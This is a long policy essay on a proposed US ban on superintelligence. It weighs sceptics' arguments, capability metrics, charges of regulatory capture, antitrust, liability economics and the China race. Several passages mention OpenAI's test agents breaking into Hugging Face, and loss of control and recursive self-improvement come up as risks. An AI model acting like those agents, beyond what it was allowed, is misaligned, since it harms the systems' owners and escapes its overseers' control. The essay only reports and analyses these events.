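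The most relevant argument is one Alexander quotes from Pinker, who objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, and on to an omniscient machine. Pinker says an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He adds that it must get its knowledge of the world from observation and experiment, so it cannot work everything out by reasoning alone.

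Alexander begins his reply with Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. In 2023, when models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, he wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The next generations of models solved these problems and much harder ones. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese report on the open letter.

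Alexander points out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found a similar general factor in rats and primates. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on any given benchmark. He also cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity and some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat. That reasoning would imply that even a cruise ship is not bigger than a person.

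The parody is effective, but Alexander hardly needs the general factor. The Statement's definition compares machines and people task by task, not on a single scale of intelligence. A machine that beat everyone at each task separately would qualify even if "intelligence" referred to nothing, so there would still be something to ban if Pinker were entirely right about the concept.

His point still holds as a warning about dates. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a related criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary school pupil and a smart high-schooler, then extended the trend to AGI by 2027. That trend line is meaningful only if equal steps along it are equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has established that they are. Alexander's 80 percent figure doesn't establish it either.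 It comes from models that companies built in much the same way, and it shows that they improved together, not that they will all keep improving past the human level. Alexander admits that progress will level off eventually, though he says there is no compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, including just below human ability. That is fair, but it is equally a reason not to be sure that the limit is far above human ability.

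Some object that AI is "spiky", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. He replies that if systems keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the tasks they are relatively bad at. This argument depends heavily on continued improvement. Hammond, who is no sceptic, observes that progress has been fastest in domains where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and hacking. Training may work much less well where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

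Pinker's remark about experiment is stronger for the same reason. A machine cannot find out whether a drug is safe by reasoning alone, and a trial takes as long as the patients' bodies take to respond. The argument is weak in mathematics, where proofs need no laboratory and where the most striking recent claims for AI have been made. Alexander cites OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI research lies between the two, since its experiments run on computers but use a lot of expensive computing time. The need for experiment would therefore slow a superintelligence down, much more in medicine than in software. It would not limit the machine to the human level, because human scientists have to wait for experiments too, and a machine that learned more from each one would still be ahead of them.

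Neither Pinker nor Alexander seems to want what Sanders wants. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents seriously, and favours careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. In Robbins's (2026) satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Rand complains that the two agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

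### Slow institutions

Marc Andreessen's version of the argument allows for very capable models. According to the show notes for a16z's podcast *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks the "messy reality of 8 billion people" will make change slower than either utopians or doomers expect. Nearly three months later, in Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*, he said that many of the biggest barriers to progress are in regulation, policy and infrastructure. On this view, even if a model could do a doctor's work, hospitals, insurers and licensing boards would take years to let it.

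The claim is plausible as a forecast about the economy, and many people share it. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, did a quick survey on the economics of AI. After looking at it, thezvi concluded that almost nobody outside the major laboratories expects a true singularity (a runaway acceleration of progress) to show up in the economy within five years.

Andreessen's argument that institutions will slow AI does much less to answer the fear of losing control. Institutions slow down technology that needs their permission, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without it. A laboratory can use a model for its own research the day it finishes training, without going through a hospital or regulator. Andreessen also wants many of these barriers removed, which would weaken the protection he expects them to provide against sudden change.

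### What the measurements can tell

METR's time horizon, the measurement people cite most often, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Sacks's post. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that with its current tasks. METR had corrected its method in March, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

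The trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled. But a model that fails at half its twelve-hour tasks is far from outperforming everyone at everything, and extrapolation is easy to misuse. Hammond noted that a simple regression on model release dates predicts a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, but doubted whether daily releases would make sense.

If steady progress turns into a takeoff, it will be because AI is doing AI research. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. If AI had already doubled the pace of research, models should be improving about twice as fast. But the top score on Epoch's index rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra,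 OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, against a trend of 14 or 15. That is good evidence against a takeoff up to September. It is weaker evidence about the following year, since companies had done much of the work on September's models before Claude's share grew.

The claims from November are hard to weigh. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had used Claude's help to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Common Dreams reported the claim as unverified. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then said that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do in the next year will matter greatly. Wang runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name, which gives him reason to believe this and also an incentive to say it.

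Forecasters disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. These forecasts used a demanding definition of AGI and assumed it would arrive before 2100. The Institute has also said that its experts seem to be substantially underestimating progress. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 percent. He was forecasting a different event, which explains some of the gap of about two decades but hardly all of it.

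Estimates of the odds of extinction are even less rigorous. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes Alexander's estimate of between one in five and one in three, and according to Robbins, Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points". He has a point, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate them. Pinker is less careful about *AI 2027*. In late November, right after discussing the extermination of humanity, he remarked that its most likely year was about six weeks away, but the passage he quotes puts the extermination in mid-2030.

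### Premature, and therefore cheap

If the sceptics are right, a ban enacted now would be premature, but the laboratories would lose nothing by it. Pinker and Korman can reply that politicians who are focused on extinction may neglect hackers and bioterrorists. That is a real drawback, though a small one beside the trillions that other opponents say a ban would forfeit.

A ban that works is worth having when *p*(*H* − *B*) is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that somebody would otherwise build superintelligence during the years the ban covers, *H* and *B* are the harm and benefit the world could expect if that happened, and *C* is the burden the ban imposes even if superintelligence never comes. Someone who thinks *B* is larger than *H* will reject the ban at any value of *p*, so remoteness adds nothing to the case. Someone who thinks *H* is larger should reject it as too remote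 only if *C* exceeds *p*(*H* − *B*). *C* is close to zero for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, but large and immediate for the Ban Act, which would also pause advanced development.

The remoteness of superintelligence is thus a serious objection to the pause but a weak one to the prohibition. It also conflicts with the argument that a ban would forfeit a decisive prize, such as beating China or curing disease. In his list of basic objections to a pause, thezvi includes both that AI has too much potential to give up and that it has too little to worry about. No one can consistently hold both views about the same technology over the same years. The case against a ban therefore cannot rest on both Trump's race to superintelligence and Sriram Krishnan's doubts about even human-level AI.

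In a single post, Sacks called AGI overhyped and praised competition because it "helps America win the AI race". These claims would conflict if the race were to build AGI, but he can say it is for ordinary AI, the kind that writes software and runs factories. That position is coherent and probably the one he holds. It gives him good reason to fight a pause, but no reason to care whether Congress bans superintelligence, which he does not expect anyone to build.

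A more cautious sceptic might say that superintelligence is unlikely soon but possible, and that even a small chance of such a large benefit is worth protecting. But a one in ten chance of superintelligence would shrink the expected benefit and the expected harm from a catastrophe by the same factor of ten, so it wouldn't change which is larger.

Waiting until superintelligence is closer makes sense if legislators can tell when to act and can then act quickly. The best-known measure of AI progress became unreliable for the strongest models in the spring of 2026, and forecasters disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive. Hammond argues that human delays have so far given researchers and the public time to adapt between models, and that automated research would remove that time. thezvi doesn't think a full pause was warranted in August 2026, but he expects that a government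 without the tools to slow AI down will either wait too long or act clumsily with whatever is at hand.

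## The charge of regulatory capture

Sceptics who think superintelligence is remote have to explain why the heads of the largest AI companies keep warning about it and asking the government for rules. Many opponents of a ban say the rules would make those companies richer. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Trump asked in September 2026 when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, claimed that no chief executive had ever asked for regulation at all. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) replies to Emanuel that executives do so all the time, citing nineteenth-century railroads that used federal rules to guarantee their profits.

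### Stigler, Yandle and Andreessen

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. If a rule costs 100 million customers a dollar each and splits the $100 million equally among four firms, each firm gains $25 million and has a strong reason to lobby for the rule, while each customer has little reason to oppose it. Stigler listed what an industry can get from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on substitutes, and help in fixing prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline into the American market since its creation in 1938.

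The answer to Trump's question is that firms do seek regulation, but not the kind that bankrupts them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that companies reported spending $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, and argues that they cannot have been paying for fewer rules. The spending does not show this, because lobbyists also fight rules, taxes and each other.

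Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Where the law forbade the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported it on moral grounds. Bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close for the day, and they could leave the public argument to the Baptists. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and as the bootleggers, chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI vendors from start-ups and open-source software. He thought bootleggers tend to win, and pointed to the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which left the biggest banks bigger.

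Andreessen also claims to have seen the cartel being planned. In an account quoted by PJ Media, he says Biden administration officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" and that he should not fund AI start-ups. He acknowledges that he was paraphrasing, and he has a financial interest because he invests in start-ups. If he is right, though, the officials wanted to control the large companies at least as much as to protect them, which is not quite the regulatory capture Stigler described.

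Yandle's story leaves open whether Sunday closing was a good law, since its effect on drunkenness didn't depend on who had lobbied for it. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which presses the charge of capture hard, notes that the big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal meat inspection since 1891 and later got the Treasury to keep paying for it while their smaller competitors took on new compliance burdens. The packers profited from the 1906 law, but few people would now repeal meat inspection. A capture argument therefore needs to show not only that somebody profits, but also that the rule shuts out rivals and does little for safety, or that a rule that didn't shut them out would work as well.

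### From "fear-mongering" to the "DMV for AI"

David Sacks has made this charge more persistently than anyone, usually against Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces it to a May 2025 podcast, where Sacks agreed that uncontrollable superintelligence and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but said that Anthropic was exaggerating them and that he suspected an agenda. He spelled out that agenda in an October 2025 post on X, accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and holding it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

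The evidence for that last claim was thin. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Anthropic had endorsed California's new AI safety law after opposing a similar bill the year before, but OpenAI had also said it was pleased with the law and Meta had called it a step in the right direction. Several large firms accepting a mild rule together is consistent with Stigler's theory, but if they all accepted it, Anthropic can hardly bear most of the responsibility. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Sacks that the company had revised its views on regulation by working with start-ups and now considered a single federal standard important.

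Sacks had a better target from June 2026, when Amodei proposed that the government regulate the most powerful models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests before release, and the government could block a model that failed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

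In July the Trump administration was itself considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with help from industry, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves under federal supervision. Sacks attacked the idea in August. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis were behind it, and that "self-regulating" was a cover for a new agency that would test and approve models for the government. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted that companies would leave their models "lined up in a queue" waiting to be tested. He added that the Food and Drug Administration and the FAA take years over new products, so China would win and the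 scheme would turn into "pure regulatory capture".

An approval queue would hold up Anthropic's models too, so the delay would amount to capture only if it hurt newcomers more, which it might well do. A start-up with one finished model and costs of $20 million a month would spend $120 million before its first sale if it waited six months for approval. An established company in the same queue could keep selling the model it released last spring. The comparison with the FDA is weaker, since new drugs take years largely because companies have to try them on patients, and nobody proposes to test chatbots that way. The length of the queue would depend on how many testers the government hired and how narrowly Congress defined the four dangers.

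### "Go ahead"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He had left his White House job by then but still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In his post, which Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes at length, he argued that the two companies were the frontier and could slow it down whenever they liked. He said that if their unreleased models were that dangerous, they should hold them back without asking for anything in return.

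*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports David Sacks's demands of the two companies. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. He also disputed the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as a possible outside evaluator. If the companies refused to slow down on these terms, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) interprets his post similarly.

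Sacks conceded more in the post than his admirers noticed. He thought a slowdown would be good business after the Hugging Face break-in and would make room for a more intelligent debate than Sanders's "shut it all down", but he objected to the government helping with it.

The offer is a poor test of sincerity, however, because a company that wanted a moat would refuse to slow down alone, and so would one that sincerely feared its own models but expected a less careful rival to overtake it. The companies also did some of what Sacks asked. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators before anyone else had agreed to do so, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

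Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing not to build a product.

### The antitrust request

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A company may slow its AI development on its own, but if several companies agree to slow down together, a court could treat their pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight. Statutes that protect joint research, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protect such a pact only in part.

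Amodei therefore asked for a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. About a week later, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

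The critics reply that antitrust law is supposed to deter companies from forming cartels. They also make an economic argument. AI companies spend enormous sums on training because each fears that the others will overtake it. If they all agree to go slower, The American Conservative argues, each can cut that spending without being overtaken. The companies' losses give this argument some support. Erick Erickson, in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion, and expects OpenAI to lose about $14 billion in 2026. A slowdown could improve both companies' results even if no one raised prices. The critics can also quote Amodei's essay, which says that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

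He presumably meant that no careful company would lose ground to a careless one. That is a reasonable goal for a safety rule, but companies also form cartels to avoid losing ground to competitors.

Lawyers have narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Companies can tell one another how their models misbehave without restricting anyone's output. They need protection mainly for an agreement on how fast to develop AI, which most resembles a cartel. By early October, the request no longer looked narrow. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated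 slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says that some smaller technology firms also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

Opposition also came from the left. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, a magazine with a long-standing interest in monopoly, calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leaders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes serious harm more likely but objects that Amodei's own company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He wants the public to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

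These writers share Sacks's suspicion but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Sacks wants the companies to police themselves under threat of lawsuits, while Karpf regards a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". If Karpf is right, the remedy for a cartel is a limit set by Congress. Amodei has said that regulation binding all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to pace them. Such a limit would need no antitrust waiver, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

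### METR and the choice of auditor

Capture can also happen after a law passes, when the regulated industry supplies the people who enforce it. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative traces the connection through Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which it says has partly funded METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

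METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but Sacks's complaint concerns its donors and their families. The ties to Anthropic look close enough that a regulator should not make METR the sole judge of the company's compliance, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. METR's best-known investigation was into OpenAI, not Anthropic.

Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years according to The American Conservative. Accenture has no comparable family connection to Anthropic, but it could lose about $200 million a year if it displeases the company. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. On this evidence, METR is less compromised than Accenture. A public agency could avoid both problems by choosing the evaluators itself and charging developers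 a levy to pay for them.

thezvi, who wants much stricter rules than Amodei does, has a different worry about the auditors. He reports that the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it takes more seriously. If so, the danger is that rules written around the companies' habits will bind nobody, which is also capture, though Sacks rarely complains about it.

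### Fixed costs and thresholds

The simplest argument is that compliance costs favor large firms. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) says that OpenAI can employ a building full of lawyers and "three guys in a garage" cannot. Suppose that audits, tests and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year. A firm with $100 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while a firm with $60 billion would spend 0.08 percent. Large companies can therefore sincerely support such a rule and still gain from it. Il Foglio notes that Anthropic now wants governments to make its competitors take on evaluators too, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

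Amodei's answer is that the rules would apply only to companies above the computing threshold. According to a Lawfare analysis of his views, he repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies outside the frontier. A tiny startup cannot train a frontier model, so it would never face an audit. The rules might hurt a well-funded latecomer that has just crossed the threshold, but such a firm has to spend heavily on training anyway. If it spends $1 billion, compliance adds 5 percent to its costs, which is unwelcome but would rarely decide whether it enters the market.

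Erickson cites the threshold as evidence of regulatory capture, arguing that Anthropic would clear it and start-ups would not. This seems backwards, because a start-up below the threshold would be exempt. A better objection is that thresholds go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, a limit that catches four companies this year may catch forty in a few years unless Congress keeps raising it. The forty would then have good reason to suspect that the original four did not want it raised.

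### Open-weight rivals

Stigler included restrictions on substitutes among the favours an industry seeks. The cheapest substitutes for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. Erickson thinks Meta has the most to fear, because its open models are only slightly behind the best closed ones. The American Conservative adds the Chinese models Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, and points out that the export controls Amodei supports would also hold back those competitors.

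Regulation threatens Meta because of what regulators may require, not because of the cost of audits, which a company that made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025 can afford. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards later or withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of this once it has published the weights. A rule that required every developer to be able to recall a dangerous model would therefore look neutral but forbid open release in practice. In August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was already preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its voluntary pre-release testing.

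The critics' best example here comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. When the company's engineers tried to analyse the attack with Claude, its safeguards against hacking got in the way, so they used GLM instead. The American Conservative concludes that Anthropic wants others to give up a weapon it will keep for itself. This overstates the case, since the safeguards were Anthropic's own and no law had required them. But the incident does show that a rule restricting dangerous abilities will also hinder some defenders, and that open models can fill the gap. It doesn't show that developers should be free to publish a model however dangerous it becomes, because attackers can download it too.

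### Product liability

Sacks's alternative to licensing is product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its defective products cause without requiring it to get permission to sell them. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats software as a product subject to strict liability, so victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. She presents this as Europe making the same choice as Sacks, but the EU also has the AI Act, which regulates AI before harm occurs.

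Liability has advantages over an approval regime because it involves no queue, no threshold and very little fixed cost. A start-up with a hundred customers can do far less damage, and so has far less to lose, than a company with hundreds of millions of users. For this reason, Erickson argued that liability would hurt Anthropic more than audits would, and he thought it telling that Amodei's September essay left liability out. Townhall's other column went further and said that the AI companies wanted taxpayers to shield them from lawsuits.

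Amodei has since contradicted that. In the November sequel, as thezvi quotes it, he writes that AI regulation "should not weaken" existing liability and that a company could comply with every safety rule and still have to pay for its negligence. He also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further. A company seeking a monopoly would normally want one lenient national rule and immunity for obeying it. A critic could still note that Amodei wants liability only where a company has failed to take reasonable care, which is easier on developers than the European rule.

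Liability works best against harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for. If a model gives bad medical advice or lets fraudsters into a bank, the victims can sue, insurers can set a premium, and the developer has a reason to fix the fault. Liability works much less well when the damage would exceed the company's assets, because a firm can't lose more than it has and will ignore any loss beyond that. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

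Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 2 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and a $20 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save the world 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion, in expected damage. It would save the company only 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, because bankruptcy limits its loss. A company that cared only about money would therefore leave the safeguard out, though it is worth five times its price. In general, such a firm takes a precaution only when it costs less than Δ*p* × min(*H*, *A*), where Δ*p* is the reduction in risk, *H* the harm and *A* the firm's assets, whereas society would want it whenever it costs less than Δ*p* × *H*. A start-up worth $1 billion would value the same safeguard at only $10 million, so liability would least restrain the firms that Sacks most wants to protect from regulators.

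Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers can also go bankrupt. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages. A liability rule would therefore impose no financial penalty for extinction, which is the outcome the Statement's signatories fear.

Liability also doesn't easily cover the case Sacks had in mind. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and had not sold them. Hugging Face might sue for negligence, but by Amodei's account the economic damage was minimal, so any award would be small. The incident alarmed people because of what a more capable swarm might do next time, while courts award damages for harm that has already happened. Sacks may still be right that the embarrassment made OpenAI more careful. thezvi thinks liability is vital but not sufficient on its own, and Amodei agrees.

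### The same charge against a prohibition

Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) extends the charge to a ban on superintelligence, listing it among the proposals that would keep Anthropic and OpenAI on top. But the argument about fixed costs does not apply to such a ban, which would cost the most to the companies closest to building superintelligence and nothing to a firm that uses someone else's model to build software for dentists. Anthropic is preparing a stock-market listing that The New Indian Express expects to value it at more than $2 trillion, and according to Karpf it claims a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who pay that much are buying the company's future models more than its present ones. The main exceptions among small firms are start-ups whose only business is building superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist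 of OpenAI, founded one of these, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, and a ban would end it.

A subtler version of the charge is that a ban would freeze the present ranking, since nobody could overtake the leaders. A limit on the speed of progress would do that, but a ban sets a ceiling on capability, which lets rivals catch up. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale and its rival's scores 90. If the law lets every company improve by five points a year, the leader will still be ten points ahead in a decade. If the law instead forbids anything above 110, the rival can eventually reach the ceiling too, and the leader's advantage in quality disappears. Customers would then choose by price, though the leader would keep its customers and data centres for a while.

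The large developers have behaved accordingly. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development and asks for pacing. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, six days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and according to Malone News it endorsed four California bills in the same essay. Miller reports that Musk and Hassabis joined Altman in supporting versions of pacing within hours of Amodei's essay. Meta's Alexandr Wang responded that alignment was essential to "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". None of them was asking for a prohibition. Some of their employees support the Ban Act, but the employees would not own any competitive advantage that regulation created.

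Yandle's scheme still requires bootleggers, and a ban might have some. Companies that are behind would gain if the law stopped the leaders. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter in the same month that he incorporated his AI company, xAI. Some might also suspect that the Ban Act helps Anthropic by making its proposals look moderate. That would be a good reason to examine Anthropic's proposals closely, but it is not an objection to the ban.

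The charge therefore has force against licensing, approval queues and coordinated slowdowns, and the Ban Act includes some licensing and approval queues. Its new department, led by a cabinet secretary, would issue approvals much like the "DMV for AI", and would have to recruit experts from a small field in which the companies and the safety donors already employ most of the candidates. The permanent prohibition has none of these features. Sacks would have more reason to say that Casar's "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement serves Anthropic than that the prohibition does, because Amodei also wants legal limits on recursive self-improvement.

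## The claim that a ban would hand the lead to China

David Sacks, attacking the "DMV for AI", complained that approvals would protect Anthropic and predicted that China would win while American companies waited in the queue. Opponents raise the danger from China against nearly every limit on AI. The argument also persuades people who reject the rest of Sacks's case. Amodei, who wants regulation and fears losing control of AI, gives China as one of his reasons for not stopping.

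At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" he worried that "we could lose the AI race", according to Bove's *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026). In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win.

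Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If the United States stopped, China would not.
2. China is close enough behind to take the lead.
3. Whoever builds superintelligence first gains a lasting advantage.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that an American superintelligence escapes control.
5. Therefore the United States should not stop.

All four premises have to be true, and the conclusion applies only to an American ban that China does not match.

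### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI development, a much milder measure than a ban. Two days after its publication, in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The ministry called on countries to develop the technology in an open and inclusive way, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Opponents of a ban can fairly ask why a government that rejects even a slowdown would accept a ban.

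But Amodei had asked Washington for more than a slower pace. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted it not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricted China's access to computing power at the same time. Beijing turned down a plan under which both countries would slow down and the United States would stay ahead. Washington does not seem to have offered a limit that would bind both countries equally, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one.

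On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The phrase did not commit Xi to anything, but Roytburg points out that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. She adds that Xi was nearly repeating what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before.

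China's record at home is better evidence, though it is mixed. Chris Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, writes in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) that since 2021 China has adopted some of the tightest AI controls of any country. He adds that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued in September that AI threatens party rule and called for still more control. But the rules Hyams lists concern children, deepfakes and workers replaced by machines, and none of them limits how capable a model may become. The party may also want the most capable AI for itself, even if it fears what citizens could do with the technology.

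Some Chinese scientists do want a limit on capability. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval. Two Chinese experts also joined Sanders's livestream on the existential threat from AI. Scientists like these presumably have less influence on Chinese policy than Chen does.

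China might have a selfish reason to accept a ban that bound both countries, because it could catch up to the limit on capability and the United States could not pull ahead again. It is unknown whether Xi sees it that way. But nothing China has said or done suggests that it would follow if the United States stopped on its own.

### Seven months, more or less

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's index of model capability. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

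Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is another rough guide to how far China trails. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. The two figures are not quite consistent, because at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, also from Epoch AI, eight points would take almost seven months.

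Differences in how the gap is measured probably explain part of the disagreement. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a trailing model seldom has exactly the same score as a frontier model. Matching it to the frontier model just above or just below it overstates or understates the gap. scaling01 prefers to draw smooth lines through both sets of scores and measure the distance between them. Different methods could therefore put the gap between the same models at four months or seven.

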